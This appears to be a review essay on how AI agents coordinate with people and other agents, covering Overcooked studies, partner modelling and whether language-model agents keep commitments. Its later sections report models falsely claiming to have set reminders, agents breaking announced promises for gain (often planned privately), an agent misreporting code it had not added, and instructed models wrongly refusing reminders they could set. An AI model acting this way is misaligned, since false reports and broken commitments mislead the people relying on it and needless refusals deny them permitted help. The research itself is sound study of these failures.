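Since 2019, researchers have tested many cooperative agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get the same points for each soup, so neither has an incentive to let the other down. But they can block each other, or both fetch a dish when one should have fetched onions.

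Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019) trained agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. These agents did well with their copies but poorly with people. Such an agent can settle into a routine that only its copies follow, such as always moving clockwise around the counter. Carroll and colleagues got better results by training a program to imitate recorded human players and letting the agent practise with it. The imitator predicts what a person would probably do in each situation, but it does not explicitly represent beliefs or desires.

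In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues managed without human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train several agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start, and save versions of them from early, middle and late in training. The result is a population of partners with different habits and levels of skill.
2. Train a new agent to score as well as possible with the whole population.

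The Fictitious Co-Play agent is given no information about minds, but it can't rely on a routine that works with only one partner. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, had 87 participants play with both a Fictitious Co-Play agent and a self-play agent, and teams scored significantly higher with the Fictitious Co-Play agent. In one recorded game, a person stood on one of two routes to the serving counter. The Fictitious Co-Play agent took the other route, while the self-play agent headed straight for the person.

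These results count against the third premise. A defender of the premise could argue that the agent may have learned to represent its partners' goals even though nobody designed it to. But an agent can also avoid a person by responding to where they are standing and how they have just moved, and a good score doesn't show which the agent did.

Fictitious Co-Play varies the partner but keeps the kitchen the same, whereas *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trains an agent with copies of itself in constantly changing kitchens, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ of them. A memorised route is useless in a kitchen the agent has never seen, so it has to learn something more general about sharing work. This agent cooperated better with people than an agent trained with varied partners did, and participants also rated it above agents trained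 with other leading methods.

Zhang and Liang (2026) combine the two approaches in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They train a population of agents in many generated environments, then train a new agent to cooperate with that population. They test the new agent with new partners in new environments, where behavioural regularities alone should be least reliable if Borg is right.

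### Building a partner model

Other designers give agents an explicit model of their partner. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025), two simulated agents start in opposite corners of a three-by-three grid and try to swap places. The shortest route for each goes through the middle, and if they enter it together, they are permanently stuck. Without a partner model, each agent sees where the other is but does not account for where it will go when planning, and they collide.

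Pitliya and colleagues then gave one of the agents separate sets of beliefs for itself and for its partner, including what the partner believes about the world. This agent plans in four steps:

1. It works out what its partner would do, given the partner's goal and beliefs.
2. It considers its own possible moves in response to each of those actions.
3. It predicts what both agents would then see and believe.
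4. It chooses the move with the best expected result.

One agent expects its partner to go through the middle, so it goes round the edge, and they swap places. Only one of them needs to anticipate the other. If both modelled their partner this way, each would presumably expect the other to go through the middle, and both would take the longer route.

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, apply the idea to an agent that plans with a large language model. The agent has a fixed list of skills, such as chopping and washing up, and estimates which one its partner is carrying out:

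1. It counts the skills that its partner seems to have completed and turns the counts into prior probabilities, adding one to each count so that no skill starts at zero.
2. It watches its partner's movements and calculates how likely they would be under each skill, using its own way of moving as a guide.
3. It checks whether the movements were very unlikely under the skill that it had previously thought most probable.
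4. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
5. If the check revealed a contradiction and the old estimate had been stable and confident, the agent interrupts what it is doing and asks the language model for a new plan.

Suppose the agent's partner, Ben, has chopped three times and washed up once, and these are the only two skills. The prior probability that he will chop is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. Ben now takes three steps towards the sink. Each step has a probability of 0.2 if he is going to chop and 0.6 if he is going to wash up, so all three have a probability of only 0.008 if he is going to chop. If 0.67 was high enough for the agent to be confident in its prediction, and 0.008 is below its threshold, the agent makes a new plan. Its estimate of the probability that Ben is washing up rises from 0.33 to 0.93.

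Goel and colleagues compared this agent with ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent that doesn't use contradictions in this way. In an open kitchen, the two identified their partner's skill with similar accuracy (79% and 78%). But even when ProAgent identified the skill correctly, it often acted in a way that didn't fit, such as continuing a job its partner had already taken over. The rate of such mismatches was 0.41 for ProAgent and 0.20 for the new agent. So a correct partner model isn't enough for coordination, because the agent also has to change its plans at the right time.

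Constantly making new plans also works, but it takes far more computation. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, the new agent scored 1,533 and interrupted itself twice per game on average. An agent that made a new plan every ten steps scored 1,490 with 43 interruptions.

The same experiments cast doubt on whether an explicit model is necessary. GAMMA, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, scored higher than the new agent in all six tests in the two other kitchens and in one of the three tests in the open one. Goel and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the language model's planning. All the partners were programs, so the experiments don't show how well either agent would work with people. The new agent models only what its partner is doing, which is close to a goal, and not what the partner believes.

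### A partner model made of numbers

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, try to capture more of the partner's thinking. They argue that a sentence about a partner tends to commit an agent to a single guess, while a vector, or list of numbers, can represent several possibilities at once. During training, two copies of a small language model play together:

1. One copy, the partner, writes out its reasoning before it acts.
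2. The training program records the partner's internal activity at ten points in this reasoning, which gives ten vectors.
3. The other copy, which sees only its own side of the game, learns to produce ten vectors as similar to these as possible.
4. After training, it produces ten vectors before each decision without seeing its partner's reasoning, and then reasons and acts with the vectors as part of its input.

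The agent is rewarded only for matching the vectors, never for doing well in the game. Even so, its scores in Overcooked improved.

| What the agent had to go on | Average Overcooked score |
|---|---|
| Only its own view of the game | 94.7 |
| An instruction to think about its partner | 96.4 |
| Training to summarise its partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Training to predict the ten vectors | 106.7 |
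| Its partner's actual intention and next action | 117.7 |

The bottom row is an upper bound, since the agent is told things it would normally have to infer. Good information about the partner added 23 points. The vectors added about half of that, while telling the agent to think about its partner added less than two points.

Sivakumaran and colleagues also asked the agent questions with six possible answers. Training raised its accuracy from 53% to 62% on what its partner wanted, from 55% to 64% on what its partner would do next, and from 42% to 52% on what its partner thought the agent was trying to do. The vectors therefore seem to carry information about mental states, although the agent also got better at predicting actions, and that alone might explain the higher scores. The upper bound doesn't separate these explanations either, because it includes the partner's next action.

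Having a stronger partner raised the agent's score more than having a better model of its partner. When Sivakumaran and colleagues paired the untrained agent with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, its average score rose from about 96 to 167. Training with the vectors added another 17 points. The first gain may have come from GPT-5.4 cooking better or from its adapting to its weaker partner. The same uncertainty would arise with a human partner.

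### Answering questions about minds and acting on the answers

Language models can answer many questions like the one about Maxi and his chocolate. *Theory of mind in robots and intelligent systems* (Gurney, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) notes that some models reach human-level results on classic tests, although trivial changes to the stories have misled them. It also distinguishes prompted mindreading, which a system does when asked, from spontaneous mindreading, which it does because the situation calls for it. For example, a cook may correctly say what their partner knows when asked, but still forget to mention that the oven is broken.

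*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on the same tasks. Teams of language-model agents had to move and arrange objects in a simulated house. Each agent had private information, could enter only some of the rooms and could send only a few messages. The researchers used only tasks that agents could complete when every agent had all the information, so failures were unlikely to come from poor navigation. At the end of each attempt, the agents also answered questions about what their teammates knew.

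On the hard tasks, the seven models, all among the leading ones in May 2026, completed about 5% of them in single attempts and answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Requiring success in all three attempts lowers these figures to 0% for the tasks and about 16% for the questions.

The gap also depends on which tasks the researchers used. A program generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that current models had failed, so their design partly explains the low success rate. On the standard tasks, the models averaged about 19% both at completing tasks and at answering questions. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. An agent can therefore do well on questions about minds and badly at coordination, or the other way round.

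Juneja and colleagues read 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the team needed but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to do something in a room that the partner couldn't enter. These cases give the necessity argument some support, because when information is unevenly spread and messages are scarce, an agent has to respond somehow to what its partners don't know.

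*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (2023) found that agents playing a game together cooperated better, and drew more accurate conclusions about each other, when they kept a written record of their beliefs. But these agents also tended to lose track of the game and invent facts about it, so the record may have helped partly by reminding them of the game's state.

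### Being easy to read

An agent can also make its behavior easy for people to interpret. In 2013, Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished two properties of a robot's movements. A movement is predictable if someone who knows the robot's goal would expect it, meaning that P(movement | goal) is high. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the movement, meaning that P(goal | movement) is high. This definition of predictability assumes that the observer knows the goal, so it is narrower than how well an observer can anticipate the agent overall.

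Legibility and predictability can conflict. If Anna knew that Ben was carrying the table to the kitchen, she would expect him to take an ordinary step left. But she can infer less about his goal from that step than from a rare, wide swing of the table, which she would hardly expect even if she knew where he was going. Legibility matters most while she is unsure of his goal. Once she knows it, a wide swing only takes extra effort and may surprise her.

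A legible agent chooses its movements in three steps:

1. For each movement it could make, it predicts what an observer would infer about its goal.
2. It weighs how clear the movement would be against how much time or effort it would cost.
3. It makes the movement with the best balance of the two.

The first step requires a model of what the observer will believe about the agent. Legibility therefore still involves some modelling of minds, although the model can be very simple.

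Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, tested this in three experiments with nearly 1,000 participants in total. They first recorded 190 people moving to assigned goals on a grid. A shortest-route model predicted only 45% of their moves, while a model trained on the recordings predicted 79%. The trained model did not represent people's beliefs, but it required their goals as input.

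Another 300 people watched agents make between four and eight moves and guessed which of two goals each was heading for. When the agents took the shortest route or moved like the recorded people, the guesses were right only 55% to 60% of the time, little better than chance. Yu and colleagues then trained agents with a bonus for moves that would help a simulated observer infer their goal. People guessed the goals of these agents more accurately, and did best when the simulated observer's inferences were based on how people really move rather than on perfect routes.

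To help players anticipate what agents would do without changing the agents, Wang and colleagues trained a separate program to predict an agent's next three actions in Overcooked. The predictions appeared on the player's screen as arrows and icons. One group of participants saw these predictions, another saw random ones and a third saw none. When the agents played with people, the program predicted between 60% and 87% of the agents' actions correctly, depending on the agent and the kitchen.

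The genuine predictions raised scores in four of the five kitchens, with both the self-play agent and the Fictitious Co-Play agent. Random predictions did not help. This is a problem for the first premise of the necessity argument, because coordination improved when people anticipated the agents better and adapted to them, although the agents gained no new ability to anticipate people.

### Planning around what people will infer

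If people watch an agent and adapt to it, the agent can take this into account. Yu and colleagues give the example of a fire that a person and an agent can put out only with both an extinguisher and a hydrant. The hydrant is nearer to the person. If the agent expects the person to take the nearest tool no matter what the agent does, it will make the long trip to the extinguisher. But if the person would respond to seeing the agent head for the hydrant by going for the extinguisher, the pair may finish sooner if the agent heads for the hydrant.

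Yu and colleagues trained an agent to take advantage of this by having it practise with simulated people, who inferred the agent's goal by Bayes' rule and then chose their own goals. They compared it with agents that had practised with other partners, on a grid where a pair scored only if both players reached the same type of goal.

| What the agent practised with | Average score with simulated people who ignore its goal | Average score with simulated people who infer its goal |
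|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| A varied population (Fictitious Co-Play) | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Simulated people who ignore its goal | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Simulated people who infer its goal | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Accounting for people's beliefs about the agent's goal helps only if people form such beliefs and act on them. With partners who ignored the goal, accounting for them lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.58. These figures imply that, in a mix of people who infer the goal and people who ignore it, the agent in the bottom row does better than the one above it when more than about a third infer the goal.

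Accounting for people's beliefs seems to help an agent coordinate with them, at least in this game. In the last experiment, 400 participants each played 30 rounds with one of five agents. Those whose agent accounted for their beliefs coordinated significantly better than every other group. The agent that had practised only with copies of itself did worst. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with varied partners, did not differ significantly from the agent that had practised with imitations of human behaviour. This again suggests that practising with varied partners can replace some knowledge of people.

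The work of Yu and colleagues is the best evidence that modelling people's beliefs about an agent can be useful. But they put the model of those beliefs into the simulated partners rather than the agent, which may only have learned which movements lead to good results with partners of that kind. An agent can therefore benefit from its designers' understanding of minds without having a comparable understanding itself.

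### Agreeing on rules beforehand

People and agents can also avoid much of this inference by following a convention. Designers choose a rule for a conflict they expect to recur and make sure everyone involved knows the rule. The agent recognises when the rule applies and follows it, and stops or asks for help when the rule doesn't fit.

The two agents in the three-by-three grid could follow the rule "go round clockwise". They would never collide, and neither would need to represent the other's goal or beliefs. But each would need three moves instead of two, given that diagonal moves were allowed. With a partner model, only one of them had to take the longer route. Under the rule, both would sometimes take it unnecessarily, because the other was going somewhere else.

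In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a few hints. If they have agreed that a hint about a single card means "play it", the listener doesn't have to work out why the speaker chose that hint. Someone who hasn't learned the convention may misread the hint. Self-play caused the same problem in Overcooked, where an agent and its copies developed conventions that no human partner knew.

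Conventions can form without explicit agreement. In the one kitchen where Wang and colleagues' predictions didn't help, the layout suggested an obvious division of labour, with one cook filling the pots and the other serving. Most teams adopted it, and their cooks then rarely crossed paths. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had no clear advantage there either. When roles are this clear, modelling a partner or practising with varied partners adds little.

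An agent that relies on a convention has trouble with exceptions, as do diners who rely on a waiter's routine. If the cook who usually fills the pots drops an onion or goes to answer the door, the agent needs a way to notice that the rule no longer fits. Goel and colleagues' contradiction check could be one way to do this. The agent could then follow the convention most of the time and look more closely at its partner only when something unexpected happened.

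### Team scores and feeling understood

Researchers can assess how well an agent coordinates with people by measuring what the team achieves or how people feel about working with the agent, and the two measures sometimes give different results.

For *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had 68 participants prepare burgers in real time with a language-model agent in a shared kitchen. They varied whether the agent had a component for inferring what its partner was thinking, and whether the partners could send each other messages. The mindreading component had no significant effect on team scores, but it made people feel better understood. Two-way messaging lowered the scores, perhaps because reading and writing took time away from cooking.

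Wang and colleagues found something like the reverse. Their predictions raised scores, and participants said they could anticipate the agent better but were no more satisfied with it. This makes sense, because the agent hadn't changed.

In some kinds of work, making a person feel understood is itself a goal. Fung and colleagues want agents to act as tutors and give emotional support, where how the person feels is part of the result. But a person's feeling understood is poor evidence that the agent models feelings. Gurney and colleagues recall ELIZA, a 1966 program that produced its replies from a script. It had no model of anyone's mind, yet some users suggested that it understood their psychological needs.

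Gurney and colleagues describe an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which an AI agent helped people avoid traps. The agent chose what to tell them by estimating which information would matter to their decisions. People performed better with this agent than with one that followed a simpler rule, and rated it more highly. Mindreading may have helped more here than in the burger kitchen because the agent's whole job was to tell people what they didn't know.

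The mindreading component may also have failed to raise scores in Zhang and colleagues' kitchen because people made up for the agent that lacked it, by keeping out of its way and doing whatever it left undone. Cheng and colleagues' participants adapted in a similar way when they steered away from the destination of an agent that ignored them. Researchers can't tell from a team score which partner adjusted. To find out, they could count how often each partner changes course because of the other, or give the human partner a second task that leaves less attention for the agent.

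Even when scores are equal, it matters whether the person or the agent does the adapting. A rested adult can work around a clumsy robot in a kitchen, but someone who is tired, hurried or carrying a hot pan may not be able to. An agent that depends on people to adapt is therefore likely to do worst with the people who most need its help.

Agents don't always need to model people's minds to coordinate with them. They can learn to coordinate by practising with varied partners, and people can do much of the anticipating themselves. But an agent does need some representation of a person's goal when the instructions leave it open, and it needs to respond to what the person doesn't know when it has information they lack. Modelling what people believe about the agent is useful when they act on those beliefs. The case for modelling people's feelings depends on whether those feelings are part of the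 task.

An agent can create expectations in its partner as well as infer them. In Zhang and colleagues' kitchen task, one message read, "I will make the next BeefBurger." Someone who receives it can start on a different burger without having to infer the agent's goal from its movements. But the message helps only if the agent then makes the burger.

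## Can artificial agents make commitments that others can rely on?

Computer scientists worked on commitments between software agents long before those agents could tell people their plans in ordinary language. They first defined commitment as persistence in a goal, and later as an obligation that one agent has to another.

### Persistence and debt

In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined commitment as having a persistent goal. An agent with a persistent goal believes it hasn't yet achieved the goal, wants to achieve it, and keeps the goal until it believes it has succeeded or never can. In a weaker version, the agent may also drop the goal if its reason for having it no longer holds.

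Suppose Anna is painting the kitchen, and a household robot tells her it will bring the ladder within ten minutes of the first coat drying. If the robot has a persistent goal, it won't stop to clean a dirty carpet on the way. It will give up only if it believes it can't bring the ladder. In a weaker version of a persistent goal, it will also give up if it believes Anna no longer needs the ladder.

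This definition explains why the robot keeps going, but it includes no obligation to Anna. If the robot wrongly concludes that the ladder is broken, it can drop the goal without telling her, and she will go on waiting. In later work on teamwork, Cohen and Levesque therefore required any team member to try to tell the others if it privately discovers that a shared goal is impossible.

In 1999 Munindar Singh described commitment as a relation between a debtor and a creditor. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines his account with later work to divide a commitment into six parts.

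| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The robot |
| Creditor | Anna |
| Condition | The first coat is dry |
| Action | Bring the ladder to the kitchen |
| Deadline | Ten minutes after the condition holds |
| Release | Anna says she no longer needs the ladder |

If the paint dries at three, the robot has until ten past to bring the ladder. If it does, it has kept its commitment. If Anna tells it at five past that Ben has lent her a ladder, she has released the robot from its commitment. If neither happens by ten past, the robot has broken its commitment. The robot can't release itself, just as Ben couldn't cancel his promise to Anna by changing his mind.

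Anyone with a clock and a record of the conversation can check whether the robot kept this commitment, without knowing anything about its goals or beliefs. This is useful when agents from different makers have to deal with each other. But recording what the robot owes and to whom doesn't make the robot do it. A reliable robot also needs the persistence that Cohen and Levesque described.

### The objection that a robot cannot commit

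A robot could keep such records perfectly and still, according to one objection, not be committed to anything:

1. A commitment in the strict sense is an obligation to someone.
2. Only an agent that can understand an obligation and answer for breaking it can have one.
3. A robot merely carries out its program, so it can do neither.
4. So a robot can't make commitments.

The third premise's claim about understanding is too hasty, because a program could represent what the robot owes, put it ahead of other tasks and explain a failure. Its claim about answering for failure is more convincing. If the robot forgets the ladder, Anna can't make it feel guilty or damage a reputation that it cares about, so she would probably complain to the manufacturer.

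The philosophers John Michael and Alessandro Salice reply that a sense of commitment, which needs no obligation or assurance, may be enough for people and robots to work together. Between a person and a robot, it can take four forms:

- Anna keeps helping the robot because she thinks it is counting on her.
- Anna expects the robot to bring the ladder because she needs it.
- The robot brings the ladder because it estimates that Anna expects it to.
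- The robot expects Anna to clear the hallway because it can't get through otherwise.

Researchers can study the two forms that concern Anna without deciding what goes on inside the robot. The other two require the robot to represent an expectation and act on it. A program can do this, but a critic could deny that the robot is really motivated.

The reply doesn't refute the objection that a robot may owe people nothing in the strict sense, even if they treat it as committed. It changes the question to whether the robot will do what it said it would. If Anna only wants to plan her afternoon, she just needs to know whether the ladder will arrive. People keep promises partly because they would feel guilty or lose others' trust if they didn't, so the robot's designers have to find something else that makes it keep its word. They also have to avoid making it seem more committed than it is, since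 Anna might then rely on it when she shouldn't.

### Working with a committed robot

Michael and Salice also had practical reasons for wanting people to feel committed to robots. Someone who feels committed may be more patient when a robot is slow, stay alert when it works so smoothly that the job becomes boring, and put more effort into teaching it.

Two experiments suggest that a robot can encourage people to persist with a joint task by appearing to make an effort. In 2019 Marcell Székely and colleagues had people play a version of the computer game Snake that became steadily more boring. The participants believed their partner was a humanoid robot connected over the internet. When the robot seemed to have put effort into its part, they played for longer before ending a round.

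In 2021 Alessia Vignolo and colleagues had people and the humanoid robot iCub take turns teaching each other movements. When iCub repeated a demonstration, it either slowed down, which made the movement easier to learn, or sped up. The researchers measured how much people slowed down and separated their movements when iCub needed a second demonstration. People did this more after iCub had slowed down for them, but only if they had first experienced it speeding up. They may have been responding to the improvement rather than to iCub's effort. The study measured how carefully people taught, not how long they persisted, so it is only indirect evidence that they would stay with a tedious task.

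Robots also need ways to manage their own commitments. Víctor Fernández Castro, Aurélie Clodic, Rachid Alami and Elisabeth Pacherie (2019) considered robots that guide people to a destination, and emphasised monitoring and signalling. Suppose a robot is leading Anna through a shopping centre and she stops to look in a window. If the robot doesn't monitor her, it will arrive without her. If it waits silently, she may think it has broken down or finished, so it should tell her it is waiting. If the lift is out of order, the robot should say so and suggest another route, much as Cohen and Levesque require of a team member.

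Agents built on large language models can promise almost anything, which creates more ways for a commitment to fail. The agent may be unable to do what it promised, or it may be able to but not do it. It may also keep its promise while its partner acts as if it won't, because the partner doesn't believe the promise or fails to take it into account.

### Promises an agent cannot keep

A chatbot that runs only when its user writes can't keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. Tang and colleagues call such a promise an empty commitment, because nothing in the agent's tools or setup could carry it out. Other examples are promising to email a summary without an email tool, or promising that a colleague will call without any way to contact one. People can't commit to what they don't control either, but they usually know when they will be awake, whereas developers seldom tell a language model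 when it will next run.

Tang and colleagues gave 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent, to four fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. With no tools and no information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. In 37.2% they made an empty promise, and in 8.7% they falsely claimed to have already done something, such as setting a reminder.

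These rates depend on the mix of requests. The researchers wrote about half of them from templates, and the models failed on 52% of those, compared with 26% of requests taken from voice assistant commands and 12% of those from customer support. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies, mostly because it told users it couldn't do what they asked. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own.

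Giving the small models a scheduling tool reduced their failures to 14.8%. But they sometimes promised a reminder without using the tool, and once their turn ended, they could no longer keep the promise. A person makes the same mistake by promising to wake someone and then going to sleep without setting an alarm.

Tang and colleagues tested three ways to prevent such failures: telling the model when it would run and what it could remember, instructing it to use the right tool or decline, and having a program check for bad replies, which the model then rewrote.

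| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in wrongly refused requests with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Give instructions | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

Stating the facts helped when the models had no tools, because they declined more often, but it didn't get them to use a scheduler when they had one. Instructions made some models refuse reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting replies seems to work best, but the same checker chose which ones to rewrite and scored the results, so it may have missed the same mistakes twice.

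Rewriting the reply makes it honest, but the user still doesn't get a reminder. To keep the promise, the agent needs a tool that can schedule reminders and has to use it before promising. The software around the model could enforce this by withholding any promise of a reminder until the scheduler confirms that the reminder is set.

### Promises an agent does not keep

An agent that can keep its word may still gain by breaking it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put nine language models in six games for three to five players. They told each model which actions it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29% for the smallest Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

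This doesn't mean that language models break more than half of their promises, because the researchers, not the models, chose the announcements. The instructions also told the models to maximise their payoff, and nothing penalised a change of mind. Shi and colleagues expect that models which depart from an assigned announcement would also depart from their own, but Vanberg found in Jena that people treat their own promises differently from a stranger's.

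Some of the departures also seemed harmless. In one game, each player decides whether to volunteer for a task. Volunteers get nothing, and everyone else gets $1 as long as someone volunteers. If three players have all announced that they will volunteer, one can back out and gain $1 without costing the others anything. On average, models departed from their announcements 73% of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

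These departures are harmless only if the other players keep their word. If all three players reason the same way, nobody volunteers and each loses $5. An announcement helps the group here by settling who will do the task, which it can't do if everyone treats it as a chance to back out.

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same kinds of game for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, took turns announcing an action and then chose what to do. They saw the results and rated how much they trusted each other before the next round.

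How often a model did what it had announced depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort any player made, but it broke 62% of its announcements in the volunteering game. GPT-5.2 broke 15% in the effort game and 97% in a game about splitting a restaurant bill. A good record in one kind of situation is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep its commitments in another.

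In the restaurant game, five diners each get 3 if they all order cheap meals and 2 if they all order expensive ones, but each gains by being the only one to order an expensive meal. GPT-5.2 agents usually announced cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and got 2 each. Llama-4-Maverick agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, so they got 3 each.

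Llama's conduct was predictable, even though others could not rely on its announcements. It almost always did the opposite of what it announced, so an observer who knew this could predict its orders almost perfectly. Someone who didn't know this and believed the announcement would nearly always be wrong.

In the second study, the agents often planned to break their word. In the cases with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaks were already in the agents' private plans. In the first study, models seldom mentioned breaking a promise when they explained their choices. The difference may be due to how the researchers asked. The second study required a plan that covered both the announcement and the action, while the first supplied the announcement and asked for brief reasoning afterwards.

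Some agents kept their announcements more often as they played more rounds, but others did not. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game, only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke about 10% of its announcements at the start of the volunteering game and over 30% by the fifth round, apparently because it learned that others would volunteer. In groups that mixed models, only some agents treated announcements as binding. As a result, some agents had lower payoffs than others in all ten rounds.

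### Making it worthwhile to keep a promise

If an agent breaks its promises because it gains by doing so, changing its incentives should help, though reminding it of the promise may not. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to change incentives, using six language models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Without any of these four methods, the models always defected.

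| Arrangement | How it can support cooperation |
|---|---|
| Repetition | The same players meet again and can retaliate |
| Reputation | Partners change, but each can see how the other behaved before |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them according to a published plan |
| Contract | Players agree to pay each other depending on what they do |

Contracts and mediation worked best. Suppose Anna and Ben play the usual prisoner's dilemma under a contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other 2.5. If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 2.5 by cooperating but only 1 by defecting, because the payments cancel out when both defect. So she does better by cooperating whatever Ben does. The payment also compensates her if he defects, which a fine paid to a court would not do.

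A mediator can get the same result without payments. It announces that if both players let it choose their moves, it will cooperate for both, and if only one does, it will defect for that player. If Ben lets it choose, Anna gets 3 by doing the same and at most 1 by playing for herself. This works much like the programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves, except that the players don't have to read each other's code.

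Repetition worked much less well when partners changed, even though the agents could see each other's records. This is a problem for agents that deal with many strangers online. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which the more successful models became more common, the arrangements produced more cooperation. This cooperation therefore doesn't seem to depend on a few generous models that others would displace.

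A contract helps only if something enforces it and the agents agree on what it means. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested agents that negotiated their own contracts while trading resources and moving around a board. Contracts worked better than ordinary trading, and those that could be turned into formal programs consistently worked best. A program can carry out an agreed exchange without anyone having to interpret the contract's wording later.

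### Promises that partners ignore or cannot check

Agents that share a goal can still let each other down, for reasons other than gain. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CooperBench* with 652 programming tasks in 12 software libraries. Each task involved two compatible features that required changes to overlapping parts of the code. Two agents each built one feature in a separate copy of the code and could message each other at any time. They succeeded only if their combined code passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

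| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report that pairs do 30% worse on average and that the gap is about 50% for leading models. Both figures are relative falls, not percentage points. The average fall is about 50% for the first three models in the table and about 43% for all five, so 30% is best taken as a lower limit. The abstract of their later version gives the figure as "at least 30%".

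Pairs can split the work and still succeed. The later version reports that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, agents running the best models failed about half the time when they worked together.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures and judged the main cause of each. In 16, an agent broke a promise or made one its partner couldn't verify. In 21, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it hadn't. The other 13 were failures to communicate, such as leaving a question unanswered.

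In one of the broken commitments, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines of the code and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the combined code. Its partner had relied on the report because it couldn't see the agent's copy of the code. The agent had nothing to gain from breaking the commitment, since both agents needed the code to work, so a fine would have been a poor remedy. The agent needed to verify its work before reporting it.

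Pairs of agents succeeded about as often when they couldn't communicate as when they could. An early message about plans was associated with fewer conflicting edits (29% of cases, compared with 52% without one), but agents could avoid each other's lines and still disagree about what the code should do. In one case, two agents exchanged ten messages and made precise commitments about where to edit a function that groups items, but they never settled whether it should treat "CA" and "ca" as the same by default, and one of them reported the wrong setting.

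An agent that ignores its partner's message may not believe it. Khatua and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that training teaches models to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible with strangers but unhelpful with a partner whose work they can't see. The agent might instead believe the message but lose track of it, or fail to work out what it means for its own code. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by attaching proof to some messages, since proof should help an agent that doubts its partner more than one that forgets.

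Letting agents see each other's work should help. Later tests used a newer model, GPT-5.5. CooperBench (2026) reports results on the full set of tasks, as well as a smaller comparison that includes pairs of agents that could only send messages.

| Arrangement with GPT-5.5 | Full set | About 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both jobs | 56% | 51% |
| Two agents with messages only | not tested | 27% |
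| Two agents that can share code | 51% | 56% |
| A leader and a member with a shared task list and notes | 61% | 62% |

With messages only, the pair still did about half as well as one agent, so a better model had not closed the gap. The structured team did better than a single agent, partly because its leader combined both pieces of work and tested the result, so it could repair some broken commitments as well as prevent them. In the smaller set, removing the notes reduced success from 62% to 33%, and removing the task list reduced it to 42%. Removing a formal procedure for requests and replies did no harm. The information the agents could look up seems to have mattered more than how they talked.

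*CoCoBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion for agents that act in simulated physical settings. Agents that planned separately did better when they could exchange messages, but not as well as when all the information was in one place. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 84.8% of these tasks, so poor teamwork is not a fixed limit of language models. The average success rate across all models fell from 49% with two agents to 43% with four, while the strongest models stayed fairly stable.

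An agent can also give its partner a way to test a promise. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), one agent built its feature and wrote a short program to check that it worked. The next agent had to keep that check passing while adding its own feature. On 14 closely connected tasks, this method raised successes from five to eight. In all three extra cases, the second agent would otherwise have broken the first one's work. On two other sets, where this problem was less common, successes fell by one. The agents also worked one after the other, and none of the methods for working at the same time did as well.

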